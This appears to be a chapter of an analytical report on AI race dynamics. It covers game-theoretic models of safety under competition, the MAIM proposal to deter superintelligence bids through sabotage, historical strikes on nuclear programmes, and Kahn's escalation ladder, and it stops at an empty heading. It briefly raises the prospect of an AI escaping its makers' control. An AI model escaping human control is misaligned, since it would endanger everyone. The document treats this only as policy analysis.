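The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* concerns information. If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses safety of μ/(en), up to 1. If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

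| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, lower enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in both rows when teams do not know where they stand, because a team cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or just spoil a victory it would have had anyway. In the top row, full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

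Adding teams raises the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when every team knows all of them. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the danger when μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is large. This is because the winner among many teams is less likely to have low capability.

Armstrong and colleagues advise merging teams, sharing technology, building trust and funding research in which recklessness gains little. They suggest sharing more information where capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping more secret elsewhere, though they concede that secrecy can damage trust. Their advice to keep secrets is awkward for arms control, which relies on each side knowing what the other has. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to the case of total ignorance, because teams knew their own resources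 but not how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test scores for their new models, which brings the race nearer to the case of full information.

The model assumes a single round, fixed capabilities and one disaster that is equally bad for everyone. It also assumes that safety work always slows a team down and that the team with the highest score always wins. The paper does not test these assumptions against real races.

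### When the leader may not win

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model two states compete, and a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is what they call decisiveness. At m = 0 each state has an even chance, whatever the lead. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10.

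Greater decisiveness usually means greater danger, because both states have more reason to gamble when a small lead almost guarantees victory than when luck decides most of the result. The effect of information also depends on m. With public knowledge, a weak state may see that it is hopelessly behind and give up, or two strong states may see that they are close and both cut safety. In a simulation with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge until m reached about 6, and riskier above that. The difference can be small. At the same settings, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a chance of disaster of about 49 per cent with either public or private knowledge if the leader is certain to win.

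Mistakes by the eventual loser matter too. If both states run dangerous tests during the race, each state's caution partly benefits its rival, so both become less careful. With maximum enmity and no information, making overall safety depend equally on both states can halve the level of safety each chooses. This shared-risk model seems closer to AI than a race with one dangerous deployment at the end, since several companies release powerful systems regardless of who is ahead.

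The historical evidence consists of examples. Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four cases by whether the rivals' capabilities were public and whether the gap between them was large:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Public capabilities | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

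The pattern fits the theory, but four cases chosen to illustrate a model cannot test it. The missile race also fits less well than it appears to in the table. The scholars think that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. Yet the build-up continued after satellite photographs had disproved the missile gap.

They also use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was feasible, and by 1944 American spending on it had reached 0.4 per cent of national income. Growing certainty may explain part of the increase in spending and secrecy, but the American entry into the war in December 1941 would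 have increased both even if the physics had stayed uncertain. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained when they went ahead with the first test in July 1945.

They use m to argue that rivals should reveal their capabilities while progress is uncertain, and keep them private when a race between close competitors nears its end. They also advise policymakers to distrust confident talk of an imminent breakthrough, because believing that a race is decisive is enough to make states cut safety. Nobody has measured m for AI, and the scholars admit that it is hard to quantify. A government could still look for signs of it, such as how often a company with less compute matches the leader's results.

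### Frustrated laggards and half-finished safety research

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a close race is the most dangerous kind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that the opposite can be true when competitors learn as they go. In their model, two states gain knowledge at random intervals. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and can use more safely. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without any risk.

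A state that is behind may be more reckless than one that has caught up. Its technology is crude, so if it uses that technology at all, it must use it at its most dangerous. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners who cut corners when they are too far behind to win fairly but near enough to win by cheating. A runner who is hopelessly far behind gives up. A tie is therefore safer than a gap when enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a fair chance of working. Otherwise the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. Close competition in the model can thus be safer or more dangerous than a gap, though Hatz summarises the model as a warning about closely matched competitors.

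If the American and Chinese governments see each other as bitter enemies, American controls on chip sales that leave China a little behind might produce the frustrated laggard of this model. Controls strict enough to put China out of the race would avoid that, and so might having no controls. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to decide whom to help or hinder. They think reducing enmity is often a better approach, since greater enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

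Their other main finding is that safety research can make the race more dangerous. Making a technology safer reduces the harm from each use but also tempts states to use it sooner. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If the powerful version's chance is above about 20 per cent, neither side deploys it before reaching the safe level of knowledge. If it is below about 17 per cent, both always do. Research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make rivals switch from the weaker version, with its 5 per cent risk, to the powerful one, with a 16 per cent risk. Further improvements would then make the race safer, because the rivals would already be using the powerful version.

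Whether safety research backfires depends on the enmity between states and the size of the advance. When enmity is high, states may already be using their most dangerous systems, and any improvement helps. When enmity is low, small advances may be worth holding back until they add up to a large one. Stafford and colleagues found similar results with three competitors, with disasters that hurt only the state responsible, and with no perfectly safe level of knowledge. These checks show that the conclusions do not depend on one set of assumptions, but not that governments behave this way. The model also assumes a trade-off between safety and performance, which would not hold for AI safety work that makes systems more useful.

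### Why a shared disaster may not deter

Nuclear deterrence relies on the idea that the worse a war would be, the less anyone will want to start it. Tan, a finance scholar, argues that this idea fails for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. He compares a nuclear first strike with the first deployment of AGI. In both, V is the value of success, π its probability, I the cost of acting and D the damage each side suffers if the act fails.

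In the nuclear case, a successful first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. The expected value of striking is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the value of waiting, which keeps the peace, is set at zero. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, a threshold that rises with D.

In the AGI case, deploying first has the same expected value, πV − (1 − π)D − I, but the value of waiting is different. If a state waits, its rival deploys, and the waiting state gets none of the prize but still suffers the disaster if the rival's system fails. Waiting is therefore worth −(1 − π)D. The expected damage is the same either way, so a state should deploy whenever V is greater than I/π.

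Suppose I is 1, and compare first strikes that succeed 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the time.

| Value of success at which acting first becomes worthwhile | π = 0.9 | π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike, D = 100 | 12.2 | 910 |
| Nuclear strike, D = 200 | 23.3 | 1,810 |
| AGI deployment, D = 100 or 200 | 1.1 | 10 |

Doubling the damage roughly doubles the nuclear threshold, but damage has no effect on the AGI threshold. Reducing the chance of a successful strike from 90 to 10 per cent raises the nuclear threshold about 75-fold, which is why submarines and hardened silos did so much for nuclear stability.

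The nuclear rows can also be read as showing how large the prize must be for a state with no rival to find AGI worth deploying. With π at 0.9 and D at 100, a racing state deploys once the prize is worth more than 1.1, although it should expect a net loss unless the prize is worth at least 12.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region because it raises only the upper limit.

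The argument depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of success. In the stag hunt, too, the shared loss made no difference to A's choice if B was certain to race (racing was better by 1 in both columns), but it decided the choice if B might restrain. Tan distinguishes the argument in the same way from the RAND model, which examines the choice before a race begins. The nuclear comparison also depends on expectations, since a government that expects an attack whatever it does gains little from waiting. The contrast is therefore partly between a calm nuclear standoff and an AI race in its final days.

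Beliefs about safety can make the problem worse. If a government thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, deploying first seems to reduce the expected damage by a tenth of D. If D is 100, that reduction is worth 10, more than the cost of 1, so the government would deploy even if AGI had no other value. Tan calls this the saviour premium. He concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, and might speed it up if each side came to fear the other's systems more. As evidence he cites the American and Chinese acceleration in 2024 and 2025, when experts were warning of catastrophe. But leaders who did not believe the warnings would also have accelerated, so the episode does not favour his explanation over this simpler one.

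### Changing what the loser gets

Tan proposes two ways of changing the payoffs. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without independent safety certification. Only the side that deploys can lose the deposit, so it does not cancel out. To match what would be best for both sides together, the deposit would have to be twice the damage each would suffer, and Tan concedes that nobody could post a sum on the scale of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help, and a government could demand one from its own companies, but no existing authority could hold the money and certify both sides' systems in a race between the United States and China.

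The other is to share the winnings, so that losing the race is less bad. With π at 0.5, D at 100 and I at 1, the loser would have to receive 49.5 per cent of the prize for the winner to wait as long as both sides together would want. The share is always below half but approaches it as the potential disaster grows. A government that takes the danger very seriously would therefore have to offer its rival almost half the prize.

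Verification can make a race safer or more dangerous. If monitoring shows the leader that its rival is years from AGI, the leader has time to test carefully, but a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system before it loses. Tan therefore wants verification combined with sharing. His model and that of Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that openness helps early in a race and can be dangerous near its end.

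In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain that needs no outside enforcer. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Similarly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives states that forgo nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. Where the rewards of being first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. The United States would have to offer it while still clearly ahead, and would be sharing technology with China, to which it now restricts chip sales.

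## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), rivals threaten to sabotage any project that would give the leader of the AI race superintelligence first. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive, but most of the debate has been about sabotage.

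### The argument step by step

If American companies were close to superintelligence, China's government would fear their success, because a state with sole control of superhuman scientists and engineers might invent weapons that nobody else could match, and perhaps a way to disarm its nuclear rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the gap in power to the one between the conquistadors and the Aztecs. China would also fear American failure. In an ordinary arms race a rival's failed weapon is good news, but an AI that escaped its makers' control would threaten everyone.

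Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, doubt that Russia would be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. A government that distrusts such promises wants to stop the project whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong.

A rival state would probably also have the means to sabotage an AI project. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as lax, and think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Closing these gaps would use time and money that a company needs for the race. Sabotage could involve cyber operations, covert physical damage or open military strikes. In March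 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though neither host country has nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the default because governments already have the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. It requires no formal agreement. Intelligence services already spy on foreign AI companies, and military cyber units already prepare ways to disrupt a rival's technology. If each government knows this about the other, neither should expect a bid for sole control of superintelligence to go unopposed, and both may prefer to advance more slowly.

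An unplanned arrangement of this kind could easily go wrong, so the proposal includes measures to keep it stable:

- Governments would not harden data centres against attack in ways that a rival might take for preparations to race.
- Companies would build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a war.
- Each side would let the other see enough of its AI work to know that no bid for dominance was under way, for example by letting it check where chips are or inspect data centres with the help of AI.
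- The two sides would discuss in advance which projects would provoke sabotage, and how severe it would be.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the arrangement to last for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. They think such an agreement would rely on sabotage for enforcement, because a wary government will not accept limits unless it can detect and stop a rival that breaks them.

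The proposal therefore contains both a prediction that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they make the arrangement safer. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is bad advice, and governments could follow the recommendation even if they would not have arrived at MAIM on their own.

### How far MAIM resembles MAD

The name invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction, but the two arrangements differ in what each state threatens and when it would act.

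| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| Threat | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| What stays exposed | Cities | AI projects |
| Sign that it is time to act | Missiles in flight or explosions | Gradual progress that a rival must interpret |
| Harm from carrying out the threat | Destruction of a country | Delay or loss of a project |
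| How often a state might carry it out | Once, if ever | Whenever the project recovers |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that made MAD work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable line to cross, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's forces survive, and their retaliation gets through. Governments keep control of their weapons, and everyone understands all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that AI does not meet four of these conditions (the clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and consider the other three doubtful.

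Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat of sabotage does not have to meet the same conditions as a threat of nuclear retaliation. A state that sabotages a project is not retaliating, so it does not need forces that survive a first attack. The target also does not need to know who was responsible, because the prospect of losing the project can deter by itself. They add that mutual assured destruction has lasted even though its assumptions have often come under strain.

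The reply answers the objections about retaliation, but it also undercuts the best evidence for MAIM, because the absence of nuclear war since 1945 cannot support an arrangement that works differently. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, goes further, saying that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Nuclear rivals were safe because neither could gain from a first strike, while MAIM requires rivals to stay permanently ready to make one.

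The comparison holds in part, because MAIM would leave data centres open to attack, much as the ABM Treaty left cities open. But exposed cities gave neither side a reason to strike first, since the victim could still have retaliated with its missiles. Destroying a data centre would itself set back a rival's AI project, which makes data centres more like the bombers parked on open airfields that worried strategists in the 1950s.

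### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja make a closer comparison by likening MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call that action preemption, although most attacks of this kind are strictly preventive. Karl Mueller, in Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, considers preventive attack the most likely way for the race to lead to war.

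| Attack | Main target | Estimated delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Osirak research reactor | Disputed; the raid may have speeded up the bomb programme | A larger, secret programme |
| Stuxnet on Iran, about 2009–10 | Centrifuges at Natanz | From very little to two years | Iran expanded enrichment |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | From a few months to two years | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors |
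| Israel and the United States on Iran, from February 2026 | Renewed attacks on Iran | Unclear | Fighting continued during the spring NPT conference |

Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it. Later research by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. After the raid, which is often described as a success, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme to enrich uranium, with far more staff and money than before. When the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991, Iraq may have been within a few years of a weapon.

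Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the wider cyber campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing.

The bombing of June 2025 did much more physical damage, yet the estimates of delay were similar. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency suggested a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Eight months after the American strikes, the United States and Israel went to war over the same programme. The delay from that war is even harder to estimate because inspectors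 had not regained full access to the sites bombed in 2025.

Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 worked better. Syria had built the reactor with North Korean help and is not known to have tried to replace it. Preventive attack seems to work best against a country that depends on one facility and on foreign help to build it, whereas China and the United States each have many data centres and many people who know how to train a model.

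The American debate about China's first bomb is an even closer parallel to the present rivalry, because the target was a large power with a programme spread over several sites. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help to restrain China or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power less than people feared and that an attack would only delay it. That September, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

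They would have been acting on poor information. In August 1964 American intelligence analysts estimated that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year, because it lacked the material. China exploded one on 16 October. The analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium from a plant whose progress they had misjudged.

These cases support MAIM in one respect. A delay of six months to two years is short for a bomb programme that takes a decade, but it would matter more in AI, where Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States. Such a delay would erase the six-month lead in intelligence recursion in the earlier example. The record is less encouraging in other respects. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, and Iraq responded to attack by hiding its work. A saboteur would also have to strike again each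 time the project recovered, while the target learned from each attempt.

### Whether the threat would deter

Even a project that a rival can sabotage may be worth starting. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state that gets it, that a sabotaged project leaves the state 20 worse off, and that holding back is worth 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability p, the expected value of racing is 100(1 − p) − 20p, which is positive as long as p is below 100/120, or about 83 per cent.

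The result depends heavily on the payoff from holding back, R, and the payoff from being sabotaged, S. Racing has the higher expected payoff when p is less than (100 − R)/(100 − S). The numbers below are illustrative.

| What the racing state expects | Holding back (R) | Being sabotaged (S) | Success rate above which sabotage deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage wastes its investment | 0 | −20 | 83% |
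| Sabotage costs no more than never starting | 0 | 0 | None |
| It can rebuild and win a smaller prize later | 0 | 40 | None |
| Holding back preserves a profitable AI industry | 30 | −20 | 58% |
| Its rival will win if it holds back | −50 | −20 | None |

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, objects that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it. If the two losses are equal, the state might as well go ahead with the programme, however small its chance of success.

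Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. If it pressed on despite repeated warnings and milder sabotage, its rivals would know what it intended. Both points may be true, but hindering a race and gathering evidence about it are different from deterrence, which requires the state to decide against racing.

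They give a better answer when they suggest that states tie sabotage to especially dangerous methods, above all intelligence recursion. A state that held back would then give up recursion but keep its data centres, customers and ordinary research. It would have something to lose, as in the fourth row, and sabotage with a 58 per cent success rate would deter it. The RAND objection is strongest against a broad threat to a rival's whole AI programme.

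The last row is a harder case, because a state that expects to lose the race by waiting would rather race and face certain sabotage (−20) than hold back and let its rival win (−50). The same problem arises in Tan's model of AGI deployment. A threat can deter such a state only if it comes with an assurance that the rival will hold back too. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney thinks China might offer one, because if it feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own in return for an American slowdown. He expects that Washington would escalate if China kept building while sabotaging American projects.

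Rebuilding, in the third row, also favours the racing state. Wildeford and Delaney point out that companies can replace destroyed data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the time and money this would take. Delaney adds that a rival can harm a project without destroying equipment, since a credible claim that someone has tampered with a model might make its owner afraid to use it. Falling training costs may still shift the advantage towards the racing state. One reader of Delaney's review noted that if the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, training that costs a billion dollars today will cost about 4 million in five years. A government could hide a project of that size far more easily.

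### Whether a state would carry it out

A state that threatens sabotage must also find it worth the risk. Rehman and colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Stopping a single training run would require hitting fewer targets, but the attacker would still be striking the home territory of a nuclear power, which might not treat the attack as limited.

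Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be more dangerous. According to Delaney, China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States could recognise as conventional, so American commanders might think a nuclear attack had begun. Chinese leaders might accept the chance of American dominance rather than take that risk.

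Suppose that American dominance would do China 100 units of harm and nuclear war 1,000, and that China sees a 30 per cent chance that the American project will lead to dominance. A missile strike with an even chance of preventing dominance would reduce China's expected harm by 15 units (half of 30). It would make sense only if it raised the risk of nuclear war by less than 1.5 percentage points. If China thought dominance only 10 per cent likely, the limit would be 0.5 points.

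Now suppose that a cyber operation works one time in ten and adds 0.1 points to the risk of nuclear war. It brings a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, so the threat to use it is believable. But one such operation would not deter a state that will race unless sabotage has an 83 per cent chance of success. About seventeen attempts would reach that level if each had the same independent chance of working, and together they would add about 1.7 points to the risk of nuclear war. In practice the target would repair its weaknesses after the first few. The believable kinds of sabotage are therefore mostly weak ones, and a state considering MAIM has to judge whether a long campaign of them would deter its rival.

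Mueller also argues that conventional attacks are expensive, which discourages states from trying them when they are unlikely to succeed, but that some ways of attacking AI targets cost very little. Persistent low-level sabotage is therefore plausible whether or not it deters anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja have two main replies to doubts about credibility. The first is that norms change. MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect governments that understand superintelligence to come to see a bid for it as something like an act of war. The second answers RAND's complaint that MAIM is "unilateral and coercive" by describing sabotage as self-defence against a state seeking total power. This may justify sabotage to the attacker and its allies, but it does not show that the United States would let its most valuable companies lose their data centres without retaliating.

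They also reply that threats can work without being exact. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example also supports their critics, because if a vague nuclear threat has protected the grid, the United States could extend it to data centres and deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on. Wildeford and Delaney describe such a policy, in which Washington would promise massive retaliation, harden its data centres and conceal its progress. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on the rules.

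Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead frightened governments to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is a fair defence of MAIM as a prediction, but recommending it can still make matters worse, because leaving data centres exposed and treating attacks on them as normal would both make an attack easier to order. Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government studies the other's progress for signs that it must strike. They note that a rival might be able to block an attack once it had superintelligence, which gives the attacker a reason to act early, when it knows least.

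### Whether superintelligence would bring dominance

A government will not risk nuclear war to stop something it regards as a commercial setback, so the argument also depends on leaders believing that the winner could dominate them. Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons why the winner might not be able to. AI could keep improving at a pace rivals can match, China could steal the leading model, and nuclear forces properly isolated from outside networks could survive.

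James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in Perry World House's collection that even a huge economic and military lead would not allow a state to conquer or safely coerce a nuclear power, and gives North Korea as an example. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to destroy nearly all the rival's weapons at once, by a method it could never test under real conditions, while the rival used decoys, moved its forces unpredictably and added new ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, governments have less reason to take extreme measures to keep a rival from getting AGI first. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side can take control.

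Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence recursion could still produce a decisive lead. They cite the expectations of AI company leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and say that states cannot base their security on hoping these leaders are wrong. The argument is somewhat persuasive, although company leaders have commercial reasons to describe their products as world-changing.

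A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, said that the gap between rivals matters more than how advanced either one is. On this view, stealing a model counts as mild sabotage because it narrows the gap. Theft could also make worse attacks unnecessary. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, sabotaging American companies would harm China's own interests.

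Nuclear weapons weaken the argument for sabotage in two ways. If nuclear deterrence would still work after superintelligence arrives, a state has less reason to fear dominance by a rival. Sabotage is also more dangerous when the target has nuclear weapons. MAIM makes most sense to a government that believes its rival's AI will soon defeat nuclear deterrence but trusts deterrence to keep the rival from overreacting today. A government could hold both beliefs, but it would need to be confident about the timing. Mueller warns that leaders act on beliefs, even false ones, so a government that wrongly fears being disarmed could still start a war.

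### Which premises matter most

Delaney, who had criticised MAIM in work with Wildeford, reviewed the debate in December 2025. He considered the case where the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, and reduced the prediction to three premises, each assuming the previous ones are true.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He thinks this about 70 per cent likely.
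2. China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60 per cent.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60 per cent too.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. If China were certain to fear disempowerment, the result would rise only to 36 per cent. If either of the other premises were certain, it would rise to 42 per cent. The dispute over whether superintelligence brings dominance has attracted much of the attention, but Delaney's figures leave slightly more doubt about whether China would attack and whether the United States would yield, so better evidence on those two questions would help most.

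The last two premises also affect each other, because China is more likely to attack if it expects Washington to give way, and Washington is more likely to give way if it believes China will go further. The estimate for sabotage also averages over very different acts. The reader who raised the falling cost of training thought China about 95 per cent likely to use milder forms of sabotage but only about 20 per cent likely to strike directly. Multiplying each figure by that reader's estimates of 90 per cent for China's fear and 70 per cent for American acquiescence gives about 60 per cent for mild sabotage and 13 per cent for direct strikes. These figures are personal judgements, useful mainly for showing that people who agree about China's fears can still disagree widely about MAIM.

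Delaney also treats each country as a single decision-maker, which he finds reasonable for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the decisions. He expects Washington to take over more of these decisions once attacks begin. Another reader doubted the assumption for China too, since older party leaders may find superintelligence outlandish, and confident technology executives can always assure them that Chinese companies are close behind. Either belief would make sabotage less likely, because a government that feels safe has no reason to order it.

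### The choice for a government

Whether a government should encourage MAIM is a separate decision that, as Delaney shows, depends on values as well as forecasts. Someone who thinks AI developers are unlikely to solve the control problem without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. Someone who expects sabotage to lead to nuclear war, or who strongly objects to sharing the future with the Chinese Communist Party, will probably prefer an American lead.

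The two views lead to opposite policies on data centres. A supporter of MAIM would put them in remote places and leave them without the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a worried rival could see what was happening and stop it without missiles. A supporter of an American lead would harden them now, invest in training across many sites and promise severe retaliation for sabotage. Leaving a company's systems open to China also leaves them open to thieves and, in some cases, to other states, and supporters of MAIM have to weigh that risk against the reassurance it gives a rival. Methods of checking an agreement and research on keeping AI under control are useful on either view. Mazarr prefers a third course: the two governments would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would make their own societies more resilient.

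No government is known to have adopted MAIM or rejected it by name. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 fits it badly, since the plan seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and calls for the data centres that handle sensitive government work to withstand attacks by the most capable states. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published the same month, emphasises international cooperation. In Mazarr's reading, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and Chinese experts mostly see a long competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

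Governments could be preparing sabotage without saying so, and neither the United States nor Israel has ever officially admitted to Stuxnet. But secret preparations cannot deter a rival that does not know about them. For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to deter anyone, at least one government would have to say, publicly or in private talks, what it would attack and why.

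## Setting red lines and an escalation ladder

A government that threatens sabotage has to decide in advance which act would provoke it and how it would respond at each step. Strategists call the provoking act a red line and the ordered list of responses an escalation ladder. The best-known ladder is by Herman Kahn (1922–1983), a physicist who joined RAND in 1947 and later helped found another think tank, the Hudson Institute.

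### Kahn's forty-four rungs

In 1960 Kahn still wrote about nuclear escalation as something governments probably could not control. According to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, the Cuban missile crisis suggested that they could manage a confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) describes 44 steps, or rungs, divided into seven groups by six thresholds. The first rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which, according to The Harvard Crimson's *On War and Violence* (1965), neither side takes the other's demands seriously. The last is "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. The examples below follow Kahn's own descriptions, as reproduced on Baloogan Campaign's wiki page *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*.

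| Rungs | Kahn's group | Example | Restraint abandoned on entering the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Solemn declarations | None |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force; unattributed harassment | Not rocking the boat |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war; worldwide blockade | Treating nuclear war as unthinkable |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Limited nuclear attack in a local war | No deliberate nuclear attack |
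| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Strike on an empty desert in the enemy's homeland | Sparing the homeland |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Attacks on weapons that avoid cities | Staying out of all-out war |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Trading city for city | Sparing cities |

A threshold gives both sides a place to stop without negotiating. In a selection of his writings by the Hudson Institute, Kahn argued that once a war had started, no other line was "so clear, so sanctified by convention, so ratified by emotion" as the one between using and not using nuclear weapons. He expected two or three uses of nuclear weapons to weaken that line, and he thought broken conventions were hard to restore, so he wanted each side to preserve existing thresholds.

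Kahn also compared escalation to a department-store lift with seven floors and several options on each. Daniel Post, a professor at the US Naval War College, explained the idea to Prospect using the war in Ukraine. Russia would stay on the same floor if it flew more air sorties, but would move up if it attacked NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine.

Many critics objected that a rival might not see the same rungs. Kevin Tebbit, a former head of Britain's Ministry of Defence, recalled that his colleagues mocked the ladder as "99 steps to Armageddon". Britain and France did not have enough weapons to go through its stages. The historian Beatrice Heuser doubts that one side can count on the other to read its signals correctly. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders tended to treat even well-meant Western acts as tricks. Kahn accepted the problem and drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that was quite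 different from his American one.

A RAND study of three crises between nuclear powers, summarised in OODA Loop's *What Does the Nuclear Age Teach Us About Managing Escalation*, adds that leaders may not notice at once that a crisis has begun, and may mistake an uncoordinated or unauthorised act for a deliberate message. Still, a foreign government can notice an attack on its homeland without knowing any of Kahn's rungs, so this criticism applies less to the thresholds than to the rungs.

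### The MAIM ladder

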